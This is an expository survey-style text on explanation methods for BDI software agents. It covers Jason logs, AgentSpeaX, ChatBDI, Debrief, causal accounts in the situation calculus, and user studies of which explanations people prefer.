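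In the second example, a robot inspects a storage site where barrels and a wall are both due for inspection. It inspects the barrels, and the human asks why it didn't inspect the wall. She and the robot each name the plan they think it should have selected, and the conditions of both plans hold. She then states that the wall plan has precedence in her version, which reveals that they disagree because the two versions order the plans differently. As with the firefighter's rules, the order doesn't show why the programmer put the barrels first.

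Dennis and Oren sketch proofs of several properties. A dialogue always ends, because each line of questioning either closes or moves back to an earlier time, and it can't go back past the start of the run. The number of moves is at most proportional to g × T × k, where g is the number of conditions in a plan, T the number of time points and k the number of plans. If the two versions contain different actions at some time, some dialogue traces the difference to a plan only one participant has, the order of the plans, or a percept. The participants can find it by never accepting anything they disagree about and always asking why. If the versions are identical, the participants find no disagreement.

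These results assume that both participants apply the rules of SimpleBDI without mistakes. But people forget things, and somebody watching a robot in her kitchen doesn't memorize a time-stamped record of its run. In the implementation, two software agents hold the dialogue, one of them labelled "human". Dennis and Oren leave forgetful participants to future work, along with how people should update their beliefs between dialogues. Such updates matter because one dialogue may reveal only one of several disagreements. For now, the method seems best suited to an engineer who knows the program well enough to predict what it should have done.

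### One log, three accounts

The human in the rover dialogue has to name plans and belief terms. A householder would want only some of the same facts, and in different terms. From a single Jason log, Yan and colleagues generate explanations at three levels, each for a different kind of reader. The implementation level is for developers and closely follows Jason's reasoning cycle. The design level is for software designers and uses general BDI terms such as goal and intention. The domain level is for users and describes only what the system does for them.

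Their example is a robot from the Jason textbook that brings its owner beer from the fridge. A rule from the Department of Health limits how many beers it may serve in a day. When the owner asks for one too many, the robot refuses and sends a message about the limit. At the three levels, the refusal looks like this:

| Level | Account of the refusal |
|---|---|
| Domain | The robot refused the request for a beer because of the daily limit. |
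| Design | The agent could not accomplish the goal `has(owner,beer)`, because no plan was applicable, and started the failure plan `too_much_beer`. |
| Implementation | The interpreter removed the goal `has(owner,beer)`, listed the plans for handling its failure with their conditions and steps, and selected one. |

Each level has its own set of event types, and two functions connect events. A mapping function links an event to the events it stands for one level down. For example, the design event in the table stands for three implementation events. Every event at the upper two levels must map to at least one event below it. An explanation function links an event to others on the same level that explain it, so a designer who asks why the agent did something gets an answer in design events rather than Jason code.

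At the implementation level, Yan and colleagues explain an event by the most recent goal created within the same intention. At the design level, they explain an action by an intention, and an intention by a goal. They require the two levels to agree, so if one design event explains another, the log events that the first stands for should explain those that the second stands for. Their explanation functions don't seem to meet this requirement. An intention at the design level stands for two log events, the selection of a plan and the creation of the intention, but at the implementation level only the goal explains the agent's actions.

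A user might ask why the robot sent its message about the limit. The implementation rule gives the goal `has(owner,beer)` as the answer, which wrongly suggests that the robot refused the beer because it wanted the owner to have one. The prototype's design-level answer is that the robot had an intention for this goal and was using a plan that Jason had labelled `p__3`. Neither answer includes the daily limit, although a developer can find it in the plan's conditions in the full implementation account.

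The limit appears as an explanation only at the domain level, where somebody has to state that exceeding it explains the refusal. The prototype doesn't include this level yet, because the level's events have to come from descriptions of what users want the system to do. Connecting the limit to the log may also be hard, because Yan and colleagues give a rule for recognising the refusal but none for recognising that the robot found the limit exceeded. The robot infers `too_much(beer)` while checking a plan's conditions and doesn't store the result as a belief, so the log may not contain an event for it.

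The beer robot also shows why a developer can't rely on the domain account. The robot's message is that it may not serve more than 10 beers a day, but in the published code it refuses only when it has already served more than 10, so it serves an eleventh. An explanation that mentions only the daily limit gives no reason to suspect this mistake, but a developer can spot it by reading the condition.

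*Towards a Multi-Level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agent Systems* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2023), a workshop paper, presented an earlier version of the framework, with the middle level written in the first person. When the log records a message from Alice and then a new belief, the agent's account reads "I believe b because Alice told me". Both versions of the tool work on log files uploaded after the run.

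### Messages for agents, sentences for people

When the listener is another agent, the explainer can send its reasons as data instead of sentences. Winikoff and colleagues define two messages for this in *AgentSpeaX*, AskWhy and TellWhy. An AskWhy message contains an action, the time of the action and optionally a foil. The agent that receives it computes the explanatory factors and returns them in a TellWhy message.

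For example, a second cleaning robot might ask the first, `r1`, why it picked up garbage at time 2. The reply would contain the factor `B:(garbage(r1), 2)`, which means that `r1` believed there was garbage at its own position at that time. If the second robot also knew where `r1` had been, it could check that place more often. Winikoff and colleagues deliberately leave it to the programmer to decide what a receiver does with an explanation.

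Sending AskWhy suspends the intention that sent it until a reply arrives, as Jason's existing question messages do. The agent can work on its other intentions in the meantime. The rules don't cover what happens if no reply comes. An agent can also send TellWhy without being asked, and the receiver then stores the explanation and carries on. An agent could do this to explain an action it expects others to find surprising, as Wang and colleagues' robot does for people.

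The messages adapt to the listener only through the foil. An AskWhy message doesn't include what the sender already knows, so two agents that ask the same question get the same factors. The listener also needs to share the explainer's vocabulary, because `garbage(r1)` is useful only to an agent that knows it refers to garbage at the position of robot `r1`.

People need these factors explained in ordinary language. Templates like those in Yan and colleagues' workshop paper can put them into sentences, but the sentences are stiff and leave terms such as `has(owner,beer)` as the programmer wrote them. A language model can produce more natural sentences. *ChatBDI* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2025) uses one as a "language actuator" for Jason agents. The agents still reason with their own beliefs and plans, and the model only translates between their messages and English.

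In *Let Me Talk to You!*, Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando add an interpreter agent between the user and the other agents. When the system starts, the interpreter sends every other agent extra plans for reporting its beliefs, triggers and plans, so nobody has to change the agents' source code. When an agent sends the user a message, the interpreter passes it to the language model and shows the user the resulting sentence. If they want to know how an agent handles a goal, the interpreter gets the relevant plan from that agent and has the model describe it.

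They tried this on the same beer robot. When asked about `has(owner,beer)`, the system describes what each of the robot's plans for that goal would do. The owner learns what the robot can do, but not why it refused her a beer last night, because the description comes from the plan library rather than a log. Winikoff and colleagues intend to combine the two systems, so that *AgentSpeaX* finds the reasons and ChatBDI puts them into words.

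Gatti and colleagues consider a system by Frering, Steinbauer-Wagner and Holzinger (2025) the closest to their own. It connects Jason to the language model GPT-4o. GPT-4o interprets a person's commands, and the BDI agent does the reasoning in a form that people can verify. Gatti and colleagues say the system uses a prompt written for one domain and handles a single command, `goto(X, Y)`.

#### What a language model can change

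Gatti and colleagues warn that a language model may distort what the agent means, and that there is no guaranteed way to control its wording. Suppose the coffee agent used its own staff card because it had one and preferred it to a colleague's. A model might turn this into "I used my own card because I had it with me and didn't want to bother anyone." The sentence is fluent, but it explains the preference with a motive the agent doesn't have, since the agent has no belief or goal about bothering people.

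Smaller changes matter too. When *AgentSpeaX* reports that the office plan wasn't usable, it means the agent found no belief that Ann was in. A model could easily write "Ann was out", which is a stronger claim. That sounds false to somebody who has just seen Ann at her desk, whereas the original meaning would tell them that the agent missed something. A model could also drop the times from the cleaning robot's explanation, which contradicts itself without them.

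Gatti and colleagues did not measure how often such changes occur. Their experiments covered only the opposite direction, from a person's sentence to a message that an agent can process. They tested sentences from ten domains, including banking, cooking and ticket sales:

| Step | Average accuracy | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the agent's term that is closest in meaning | 82.9% | 87.3% |
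| Recognising the type of message, such as a statement or a question | 63.6% | Over 90% |
| Producing exactly the right content | 25.2% | 45% |

The type and the content were both right in 17.5 per cent of cases. Some errors were trivial, such as a wrong capital letter or missing quotation marks, and Gatti and colleagues expect simple post-processing could fix these. They used small models that run on a laptop, so a current large model would probably do much better.

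Errors in this direction also affect explanations, because an agent that receives the wrong question may fluently answer something the user never asked. Most of the mistakes about message type involved requests for information that were not phrased as questions, such as sentences beginning with "tell". ChatBDI's one safeguard is to tell the user that it didn't understand when none of the agent's terms is close enough in meaning to her sentence. The test sentences were statements and requests for facts, though, and did not include the question "why did you do that?"

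The explanations would need a different check. Each generated sentence could be translated back into factors and compared with those the agent supplied, but this would require turning ordinary language into exact content, which the tested models did worst. A simpler precaution is to show the agent's own factors next to the sentence, for listeners who can read them.

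## Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Showing a listener the agent's own factors is useful only if those factors produced the action. A person can act out of habit and afterwards give a reason that sounds better, and a program can mislead in a similar way if its explanations don't come from its decisions. There is an argument that BDI agents are safe from this:

1. A BDI agent's explicit goals and beliefs produce its actions.
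2. The log records the goals and beliefs that were at work.
3. The explainer reports only what is in the log.
4. Therefore, the explanation names the agent's actual reasons.

Winikoff and colleagues rely on an argument of this kind in *AgentSpeaX*. They want explanations to come from the record of a run, so that an agent explains what it did rather than what its plans suggest it should have done. The argument is strong for a small hand-written program with a complete log. If the coffee agent reports that it had money, the interpreter did check for money before it picked the shop plan. But names can mislead, something other than the named goals and beliefs can determine the choice, and an item can appear in the log without having affected the choice.

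### Goals and beliefs without their names

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticized researchers for giving parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL. A researcher who calls the main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed that the program understands instead of showing it, and may mislead himself most of all. Melanie Mitchell quotes the complaint in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) and finds that the habit persists, for instance in IBM's statement that Watson understands context and nuance in seven languages. McDermott's remedy, quoted on the web page *wishful mnemonics* (2023), was to call the loop G0034 and see whether anyone was still convinced that it understood.

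BDI languages are an obvious target, since "goal" is one of the two names he picked. Here is the coffee rule after his treatment:

```
+!g17 : b4
    <- a1(p2); a5(p2); a9(p2).
```

The interpreter runs this rule just as it ran the old one. If asked why it did `a1(p2)`, the agent can answer that it had the goal `g17` and believed `b4`. The answer is still correct, because the interpreter would not have picked the plan without that goal and belief. The renaming removes only the suggestion that `g17` has something to do with coffee.

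How well "I wanted coffee" explains an agent's behavior depends on how the agent uses the symbol for that goal. In GOAL, the interpreter drops a goal once the agent believes it has achieved it, so an agent with the goal of having coffee gives up its trip to the shop when somebody hands it a cup. In Jason, a goal like this works mainly as a trigger. If somebody hands the agent a cup on the way, it still goes to the shop and buys another, unless the programmer has written a check. "I wanted coffee" therefore describes the GOAL agent fairly well, but it describes the Jason agent more loosely, because that agent is carrying out a routine for buying coffee.

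Beliefs raise the same problem. Suppose the firefighter adds the belief `victim` whenever a heat sensor detects something warm of roughly human size, and it enters a burning house after the sensor detects a hot-water tank. It explains that it went in because it believed there was a victim. If the sensor nearly always responds to people, the agent had a false belief and the explanation is faithful. If the sensor responds to anything warm, the belief should have been called `warm_object`, and the explanation wrongly implies that the agent is concerned with people. The log is identical in both cases, so only someone who knows what the sensor responds to can tell which one applies.

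Goal names near the top of a goal-plan tree are the hardest to check because they are furthest from anything the agent senses or does. The negotiation agent's designers gave it the goal of a trip around the world without changing any of its actions. If they renamed the goal "write a novel" and kept the shape of the tree, the agent would presumably make the same bids. One can defend the explanation on the grounds that the agent plays a character who wants to travel. This defence doesn't work for a household robot, because its owner wants to know about the robot itself.

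### When a learned component makes the choice

Even if every name is accurate, the goals and beliefs may leave several plans usable. An ordinary Jason agent then picks the first usable one in the file. An explanation that omits the order of the plans is incomplete, but anyone with the program can look it up. If a neural network picks the plan, the basis for the choice is in its numerical weights, where nobody can look it up in the same way.

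Agiollo and Omicini surveyed 98 works that combine machine learning with BDI agents or similar designs. Machine learning was most often used for planning, in 62 works, and in 51 of these the agent generated plans. Large language models appeared in 50 of the 98. The survey includes agents that were not designed as BDI agents but have parts that correspond to beliefs, goals or plans, so these figures are a poor guide to how common learned components are in languages such as Jason. They do show that the argument's first premise is no longer safe to assume.

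How much an agent with a learned component can still explain depends on where that component is. In a system by de Mello and colleagues, a neural network processes the agent's perceptions, and its output becomes a belief that a plan requires. Montagna and colleagues gave a Jason agent a service that suggests actions using a decision tree, a learned series of yes-or-no tests. The suggestions arrive as beliefs, and the agent decides whether to follow them or rely on knowledge from human experts. In both systems, the log can still show which belief led to the action. That explanation is faithful, but it doesn't cover how the learned component produced the belief.

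A component that selects plans makes the agent's choices harder to explain, because it does part of the deliberating. Singh and colleagues used decision trees to estimate how likely each plan was to succeed, and updated the trees from experience. An ordinary log would show that two plans were usable and which one the agent took, but not the estimates that decided the choice. A programmer can log the estimates along with the tests that produced them. The agent might then explain that it avoided a plan because the plan had usually failed when the door was shut. With a neural network, the programmer can log a score for each plan, but the scores show only which plan won, not why it scored higher.

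When a language model writes the plans, even the steps come from outside the symbolic program. Agiollo and Omicini note that most of these models produce plans as text, which is difficult to verify, and that few works generate plans in a strict symbolic form. Winikoff and colleagues warn that plans written by language models lack a stable structure and may make behaviour harder to trace.

If the model writes a plan with a trigger and a context condition, and an ordinary interpreter tests the condition and executes the steps, the agent can still explain its use of the plan as well as if a programmer had written it. In either case, the log doesn't contain the reasons for choosing those steps. The main practical difference is that the log has to store the text of each plan the model writes, because there may be no permanent library in which to look it up later.

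The reply doesn't cover agents in which the model also does the interpreter's work. Some agents in the survey store their beliefs, goals and plans as text, which a model processes to decide what to do. The text may include a line labelled "goal", but no rule ensures that the model's choice depends on it. Other agents have no such line, and their intentions exist only as patterns of numbers inside the model. Agiollo and Omicini object that nobody can then check what the agent intends. The way an AgentSpeak interpreter works guarantees that the goal contributed to the action, but for either kind of agent described here, it would take experiments to establish this.

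In 25 of the 98 works, the model keeps changing as it learns after the agent is deployed. To explain such an agent's past action, one needs the version of the model it was using when it acted, as well as the beliefs it held then.

### Beliefs that are there for the listener

The second premise says that the log records the goals and beliefs that were at work. A belief can appear in the log, and even pass the interpreter's tests, and still seem to have done no work. The background beliefs that Harbers and colleagues recommend are of this kind, such as the firefighter's belief about what explosion meters measure. In AgentSpeak notation, its plan for fetching the meter might look like this:

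```
+!get_meter : at_scene & measures(meter, explosion_danger)
    <- goto(truck); take(meter).
```

The agent can now say that it fetched the meter because of this belief. Whether this is true depends on where the programmer put the belief. If she had attached it only to the explanation text, the belief would be true but the word "because" would be wrong. Harbers and colleagues put it in the adoption conditions, so the interpreter tests it. If somebody deleted the belief, the agent would leave the meter in the truck, so by that standard the belief is one of the causes of the action.

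This standard is too easy to meet. The programmer could have written `colour(grass, green)` in place of the belief about meters. The interpreter would have tested it in the same way, the agent would have left the meter in the truck if it lacked that belief, and an explainer would have reported that the agent fetched the meter because it believed that grass is green. The belief about meters is a sensible reason because of its connection with the goal, which the program doesn't represent. The programmer does understand this connection, so the belief is better described as her reason for including the step than as the agent's reason for taking it.

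A small change to the program would make the belief the agent's own reason:

```
+!measure(Danger) : measures(Tool, Danger)
    <- goto(truck); take(Tool); use(Tool).
```

`Tool` and `Danger` are variables. When the agent has the goal of measuring explosion danger, it searches its beliefs for something that measures explosion danger and fetches whatever it finds. If the belief named a different instrument, the agent would fetch that instead. The agent uses the content of the belief to choose what to fetch, so a belief about grass could not replace it.

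Harbers and colleagues built these agents for use in training, and they say a model need not resemble human reasoning as long as its explanations are useful. But they also criticise earlier systems for not taking explanations directly from the models that produce the behaviour, and an explanation that cites a background belief meets that standard only formally. The agent could avoid the problem by leaving out "because" and saying, "I'm fetching the explosion meter. It measures explosion danger."

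### True factors that made no difference

The explainer can also report too much. One procedure in *AgentSpeaX* removes from an action's precondition whatever earlier steps have already secured. Winikoff and colleagues describe this procedure as sound but not necessarily minimal. What remains should be enough, together with those steps, to guarantee the precondition, but it may include more than necessary. They hold, as they do for the explainer's assumptions, that the extra factors are never incorrect. Apart from the problem with alternative preconditions, such as a card or a code, this seems right if "incorrect" means that the agent did not have a reported goal or belief.

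A factor can be correct in this sense without having affected the action. Suppose the coffee agent compares all usable plans and always prefers the shop, which has the best coffee. Ann is out, so the office plan is unusable. Under the general rules of *AgentSpeaX*, the explanation includes the fact that the agent did not believe Ann was in. This is true, but the agent would have gone to the shop even if she had been in. A listener who hears that Ann was out will probably conclude that the agent would otherwise have gone to her office.

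The version for Jason avoids this because it mentions only unusable plans that came earlier in the file than the one the agent took, and the agent would have taken any one of these instead if it had been usable. So Jason's crude way of choosing plans has an advantage for explanation. The general rules could do the same by leaving out any unusable plan that the agent would have ranked below the plan it took, provided that its preferences also cover unusable plans.

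The assumptions also make the explainer leave things out, including how the agent inferred a belief from the absence of information. If the firefighter infers `safe_to_enter` because it finds no report of explosion danger, the explainer can report that the agent believed the house was safe, but not that this belief rested on a missing report. The explanation can still be sound, because soundness only rules out false factors, but an investigator looking into an accident would lack the fact she most needed.

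The guarantee also applies only from the trace onwards. Winikoff and colleagues point out that translating the cleaning robot's run by hand didn't affect the correctness of the computation. However, a mistake in the translation would have produced a correctly computed explanation of something the robot didn't do.

### Making the decision again

A direct way to test whether Ann's absence mattered is to put her back in the office, have the agent choose again, and see whether it still goes to the shop. *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) describes Debrief, an explainer built on this idea, which answers questions about a simulated fighter pilot called TacAir-Soar. The pilot runs on Soar, an architecture that does all its processing with if-then rules. A Soar program can't inspect its own rules, a deliberate restriction that reflects how hard people find it to introspect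 on their own memory. Unlike an explainer for Jason, Debrief therefore can't read the conditions of the rule behind a decision and has to work them out by experiment.

During a mission, Debrief stores each decision that a programmer has marked as explainable, along with whatever has changed in the pilot's state since the last one. Afterwards, a user can select a statement such as "I started using my weapons" and ask why. Debrief reconstructs the state in which the pilot made that decision, disconnects the pilot from its sensors and controls, and has it decide again. If the pilot makes the same choice, Debrief removes one attribute from the state and repeats the trial to see whether the choice changes, which would show that the attribute mattered. When the attribute is an object with attributes of its own, such as the other aircraft, Debrief tests those too.

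Debrief needed seven trials with altered states to explain the decision to use weapons. Two established that the other aircraft mattered, and five identified which facts about it did. Among these facts were that the pilot knew the aircraft was hostile, that the pilot had chosen an approach path and that the rules of engagement allowed the pilot to fire. The trials also reveal alternatives, and Debrief reported that in slightly different circumstances the pilot might have flown towards the other aircraft to close the distance. Soar stores the result of each trial as a new rule, so Debrief needs fewer trials when it later explains a similar decision.

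US Naval Reserve pilots who tried Debrief often wanted to question statements in its explanations, so Johnson extended the system to explain beliefs. It looks for the moment a belief arose, identifies the decision that produced it and tests that decision in the same way. For example, the simulated pilot believed it was allowed to fire because it knew the aircraft was hostile, had identified it electronically and had received confirmation from a radar plane.

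This method can find things that a log doesn't contain. For example, the firefighter whose rule for fires comes first in the file makes victims wait at every fire. If an explainer removed the danger of explosion and had the agent choose again, it would still fight the fire, whereas a correctly written agent would go to the victim. Nobody has to know the order of the rules to discover this. The method also works on a learned component, since one can vary the inputs to a neural network without understanding its weights. It doesn't help with background beliefs, however, because removing either the belief about meters or the one about grass would change what the agent does.

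Debrief's explanations can include only attributes that a programmer has listed as relevant. Debrief also saves the state only after the pilot has chosen, when the choice may already have altered it. If the pilot doesn't repeat its choice in the first trial, Debrief searches for a mixture of the saved state and the one before it in which the pilot does. When Debrief removes an attribute, the pilot may work it out again, so Debrief has to check for this.

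Absent conditions are a more serious problem for BDI agents. Johnson reports that Debrief may not detect that the pilot made a decision because something was missing, unless the programmer has stored an explicit value such as "unknown". BDI programs routinely depend on absence, as when the firefighter uses foam because there is no water. To test such a reason, an explainer has to add a belief instead of removing one, and there is no limit to the beliefs it could add. The plan library would help, because it shows which beliefs appear in the conditions of other plans.

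The XAI systems that followed Debrief in training simulations mostly could not report the characters' reasons for acting, because they lacked access to the characters' motives.

### One search, two possible motives

Harbers and colleagues object that Debrief works out what an agent's beliefs must have been and has no access to the actual ones. This is not quite fair, since Debrief does store the pilot's state at each decision. What it works out is which parts of the state mattered. The objection has more force when an action has two sufficient motives, as with the firefighter who may search a basement on his own initiative or on his commander's orders. As an illustration, suppose that his own initiative comes from hearing a noise:

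```
+!next_task : ordered(basement)  <- search(basement).
+!next_task : noise(basement)    <- search(basement).
```

An explainer could consult the log, or it could remove one belief at a time and see whether the agent still searches:

| What the agent believed | Result from the log | Result from removing beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| It had an order | It used the plan for orders | The order mattered |
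| It had heard a noise | It used the plan for noises | The noise mattered |
| Both | It used the plan for orders | Neither mattered |

The last result is wrong, since an agent with neither belief would not have searched. When the explainer removes the order, the noise is still enough to make the agent search, and vice versa. Removing beliefs in pairs would solve this, but 20 beliefs make 190 pairs to test. Comparing the agent's selected plans instead of its actions would also help, because the explainer would then see that removing the order makes the agent switch plans.

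The log gives a definite answer for this case, but that answer can also mislead. The commander hears that the agent was following her order and may conclude that cancelling the order would have kept it out of the basement, when it would have gone in anyway. She needs the log to learn which plan the agent was using and the experiment to learn what it would have done without her order.

The definite answer also depends on how the programmer wrote the rules. She could have combined them into one plan with the condition `ordered(basement) | noise(basement)`, where the bar means "or". The agent would behave the same, but the log would show only one plan, with a condition that both beliefs satisfied. The interpreter may have stopped checking once it found the order, but that hardly makes the order the agent's motive. There may be no further fact about which belief was the real reason.

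### Defining reasons as causes

Some researchers define an explanation in terms of causes from the start. Rostamigiv and Khan (2023), in *Explaining Agent Behaviour via Causal Analysis of Mental States*, use the situation calculus, a logic in which every change results from a named action. They start with a sequence of actions and an effect. An action causes the effect if it makes the effect true and no later action makes it false again. Earlier actions that made this action possible are indirect causes. Rostamigiv and Khan also apply the definition to intentions, so that one can ask what caused an agent to intend something. An action `a` then explains an effect if either of these conditions holds:

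- `a` is a cause of the effect.
- Some other action explains the effect, an agent did that other action with a certain intention, and `a` caused the intention.

In their example, a rescue drone has to reach a destination and would normally fly there through location L1. After takeoff, a controller tells it about a thunderstorm at L1 and asks it to visit another location, L1′. The drone flies to L1′ and then to its destination. Its flight to L1′ is a correct but not very informative explanation of why it visited L1′. The drone flew there because it intended to visit L1′, and the controller's request was the only cause of that intention, so the request also explains the visit. A similar message that the controller sent to a second drone doesn't explain the visit, because it didn't cause the first drone's intention.

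An explanation from a goal-plan tree usually ends with the agent's main goal. An explanation based on this definition can go back further, to the event that gave the agent that goal. The definition can also be used to separate the firefighter's two motives if they arose at different times. If the order came first and made the agent intend to search the basement, the later noise didn't cause the intention, because the agent already had it.

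The definition doesn't always select what a listener wants to know, though. Someone who asks why the drone didn't take its usual route would expect to hear about the thunderstorm, but under the definition, the warning about it caused neither the visit to L1′ nor the intention behind it. Taking off does count as an indirect cause of the visit, because the drone can't fly anywhere until it has taken off, but few listeners would want to hear that.

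Rostamigiv and Khan also assume a separate module that recognises the intention behind each action, without specifying how it works. If the module identifies the wrong intention, the explanation will give the correct cause of an intention that the agent didn't have. For a BDI agent, the log could replace this module, because it records which intention each action belonged to. The framework would still cover only actions whose outcomes are certain and that happen one at a time in a known order, and only agents that adopt every goal they are asked to.

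## What people make of the explanations

Researchers who test these explanations on people measure which explanation people prefer, how well they understand the agent afterwards, and how much they trust it. A good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on the others, since someone may like an explanation that teaches her nothing, or trust an agent less once she learns how it works. Most results on BDI agents concern preference.

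### Goals, beliefs and the action's place in the tree

In three early studies, Harbers and colleagues tested the fixed patterns, which explain an action by citing one goal or belief a set distance away in the tree. Working agents generated all the explanations.

Eight instructors from the Royal Netherlands Navy took part in the first study. Each spent about 20 minutes in a simulated fire aboard a ship, where software agents played some of the other characters. The instructors then explained 12 actions from the scenario in their own words, giving the explanations they thought would be most useful to trainees. Finally, they chose the most useful of four ready-made explanations for each action.

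The second study had 20 participants who were new to firefighting. After a briefing about a house fire, they went through 16 actions by the leading firefighter and, for each, chose the explanation that best helped them understand his job. The table shows both groups' choices as percentages and classifies the actions by their relation to the goal above them.

| Relation | Who chose | Goal directly above | Goal two levels above | Belief needed for the action | Fourth option |
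|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `all` | Instructors | 33 | 50 | 13 | 4 |
| `all` | Novices | 25 | 16 | 50 | 9 |
| `seq` | Instructors | 51 | 21 | 28 | 0 |
| `seq` | Novices | 43 | 14 | 34 | 10 |
| `one` | Novices | 8 | 8 | 85 | 0 |
| `if` | Novices | 2 | 2 | 97 | 0 |

The fourth option was a belief from higher up the tree for the instructors, and the next goal or action for the novices.

The novices chose beliefs most often for `one` and `if` actions, which makes sense. With a `one` action, the goal of extinguishing a fire would explain using either water or foam, but the belief that there is no water explains only the foam. With an `if` action, the condition determines whether the agent acts at all.

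Overall, the instructors tended to choose goals and the novices beliefs, but the instructors' list contained no `one` or `if` actions, so it is fairer to compare only the two relations that both groups saw. For steps in a sequence, the instructors chose a goal 72 per cent of the time and the novices 57 per cent. For `all` actions, the figures were 83 and 41 per cent, but the instructors' figure comes from only three actions and eight people.

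The third study was about making pancakes, which the 30 participants already knew how to do. Each rated explanations of a virtual cook's actions for usefulness, from 1 to 5. Ten people rated each pattern, with these average scores:

| Relation | Goal directly above | Belief needed for the action | Next goal or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| `all` | 3.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| `one` | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| `seq` | 2.9 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

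In the cooking study, explanations that cited goals scored higher than those that cited beliefs for every relation, even for `one` actions, where the firefighting novices had overwhelmingly chosen beliefs. Mentioning the next step helped only when the cook could do the actions in any order.

Harbers and colleagues suggest that expertise may explain the difference between the studies. They cite Malle's view that beliefs are harder to infer than goals. A novice can guess that a firefighter wants to put out the fire, but not that the water has run out. Experts may not realise what a beginner could work out alone, or they may care more about the larger purpose of an action. But the navy instructors taught for a living, so their judgement of what helps a trainee deserves some weight.

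However, the studies also differed in subject and method. The firefighting participants picked one explanation from a list, while the cooks scored explanations of a single kind. The instructors judged what would help somebody else, while the novices judged what helped them. Expertise is a plausible reason for the difference in results, but these studies can't separate its effect from those of subject and method.

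#### One item or two

The instructors' own explanations were short. Of the 88 they wrote, 62 contained one item and 26 contained two, an average of 1.3. Harbers and colleagues could classify every item as either a belief (52) or a goal (62). They had no separate category for valuings, so the figures don't show how often an instructor mentioned a preference.

At the end of the pancake study, participants saw the cook's whole goal tree and marked the items they would use to explain each action. They marked an average of 1.7 items per action, or 1.5 excluding one person who marked far more than the rest, and they often combined a belief with a goal.

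This may be why none of the ready-made explanations scored well. Harbers and colleagues describe the best scores as above the average of 2.5, but the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 5 is 3, so the best pattern for steps in a sequence scored just below it. Each of these explanations contained a single item. Broekens and colleagues concluded from the same study that every action seems to need at least one more item besides the goal directly above it. For a step in a sequence, they would add the belief that made the step possible.

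### Children, parents and a diabetes robot

Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues (2017), in *Personalised Self-Explanation by Robots*, compared 19 children aged 8 to 11 with 19 parents at a camp for children with type 1 diabetes. A humanoid robot told them about nine things it had done to help an imaginary boy. For each, it offered one explanation based on a belief and one based on a goal, and participants chose the one that better helped them understand the action.

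For example, the robot had told Jimmy to take dextrose when his blood sugar was too low. The belief was that Jimmy did not yet know how to correct his blood sugar. The goal was to teach him how to cope with such episodes.

Children and adults both preferred goals as explanations. The median child chose the goal for six of the nine actions and the median adult for seven. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.042, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ), and one action in nine hardly justifies separate explanation rules for children and adults.

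Kaptein and colleagues suggest that adults want to know what a lesson is for, or that the children were more willing to take the robot's point of view, which helps in understanding its beliefs. They did not test either idea. Both groups live with diabetes, so their general preference for goals fits the pattern among experts, but the study had no group of newcomers for comparison.

#### Three months with an agent that explains itself

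The same researchers later studied what children do when an agent explains itself in everyday use. In *Evaluating Cognitive and Affective Intelligent Agent Explanations in a Long-Term Health-Support Application* (Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues, 2019), they gave 48 children aged 6 to 14 a diabetes app with a virtual version of the robot. The children used it for two and a half to three months. The robot asked quiz questions, gave tips and suggested tasks, such as watching a video.

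Each child alternated between three versions of the robot. One explained itself in terms of its beliefs and goals. Another rephrased such reasons as feelings, so "I want you to learn this" became something like "I would be happy for you if you learned this". The third gave no explanations. The researchers measured how often the children followed a suggestion, how long they kept playing the quiz, and how often they asked for another tip or for an explanation.

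The only clear difference was that the children followed the robot's suggestions more often when it did not explain them. Children who heard what a task was meant to teach may have skipped it because they thought they already knew it. The number of tasks they completed does not show whether the explanations saved them time or led them to miss a lesson they needed.

A single effect among several measures could also be due to chance. Still, this experiment deserves attention because it had the children use a working agent for months and measured their behaviour rather than their opinions.

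### Valuings and the length of an explanation

None of these explanations stated a preference between options. In *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023) surveyed 74 people to find out whether people want to hear about preferences. They recruited participants mainly through university lectures, emails to students and social media.

The participants imagined having a phone assistant called SAM. SAM knows that its user gets home on foot, by bicycle or by bus. One day, it buys her a bus ticket without asking, which surprises her because she usually walks or cycles. She presses a button marked "please explain".

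The full answer has five parts. There was no bicycle, and there was money for the bus (two beliefs). The bus was quicker than walking, and SAM believed that speed mattered most to the user (a valuing). SAM had to buy a ticket so that she could take the bus (a link, which explains one action as preparation for another). Finally, SAM wanted to allow her to catch the bus (a desire). Each participant rated and ranked five versions of this answer:

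| Version | What it contained | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| E2 | Beliefs and the valuing | First |
| E1 | Everything | Joint second |
| E3 | The valuing only | Joint second |
| E4 | Beliefs only | Joint fourth |
| E5 | Beliefs and the desire | Joint fourth |

The three versions with a valuing ranked above the two without one. Winikoff and Sidorenko used a statistical model to estimate how each ingredient changed the odds that people preferred an explanation. A valuing multiplied the odds by about 11, beliefs by 2.3 and a desire by 1.7, while a link reduced them by about two thirds. The effect of a valuing is large, but the factor of 11 may be too high. E2 and E4 differ only in the valuing, and a separate model of the five versions put the odds of preferring E2 to E4 at just under five to one.

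The scenario may have contributed to the preference for valuings, though. SAM's user could also have walked home. The missing bicycle explains why she didn't cycle, and the money explains how she could take the bus, but only the valuing explains why SAM chose the bus over walking. If she had cycled home every day, the missing bicycle might have been enough of an explanation. The participants may simply have preferred the versions that answered the user's question, which here required a valuing. However, an earlier survey with a different scenario also found that people favoured valuings, so the preference isn't peculiar to SAM.

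The result for links is less certain. Only E1 contained a link, and it was also the longest version, so people may have marked it down for its length. Winikoff and Sidorenko therefore don't recommend dropping links yet.

They conclude that single-factor explanations, like those in the earlier studies, are too short, because people preferred E2 to the valuing alone. But length predicted little about people's preferences, since the valuing alone did as well as the full five-part answer. E2 has three parts, while the navy instructors used one or two. These findings are compatible if the right length depends on the question. The instructors were explaining steps in a professional routine, whereas SAM had to explain a surprising choice among three options.

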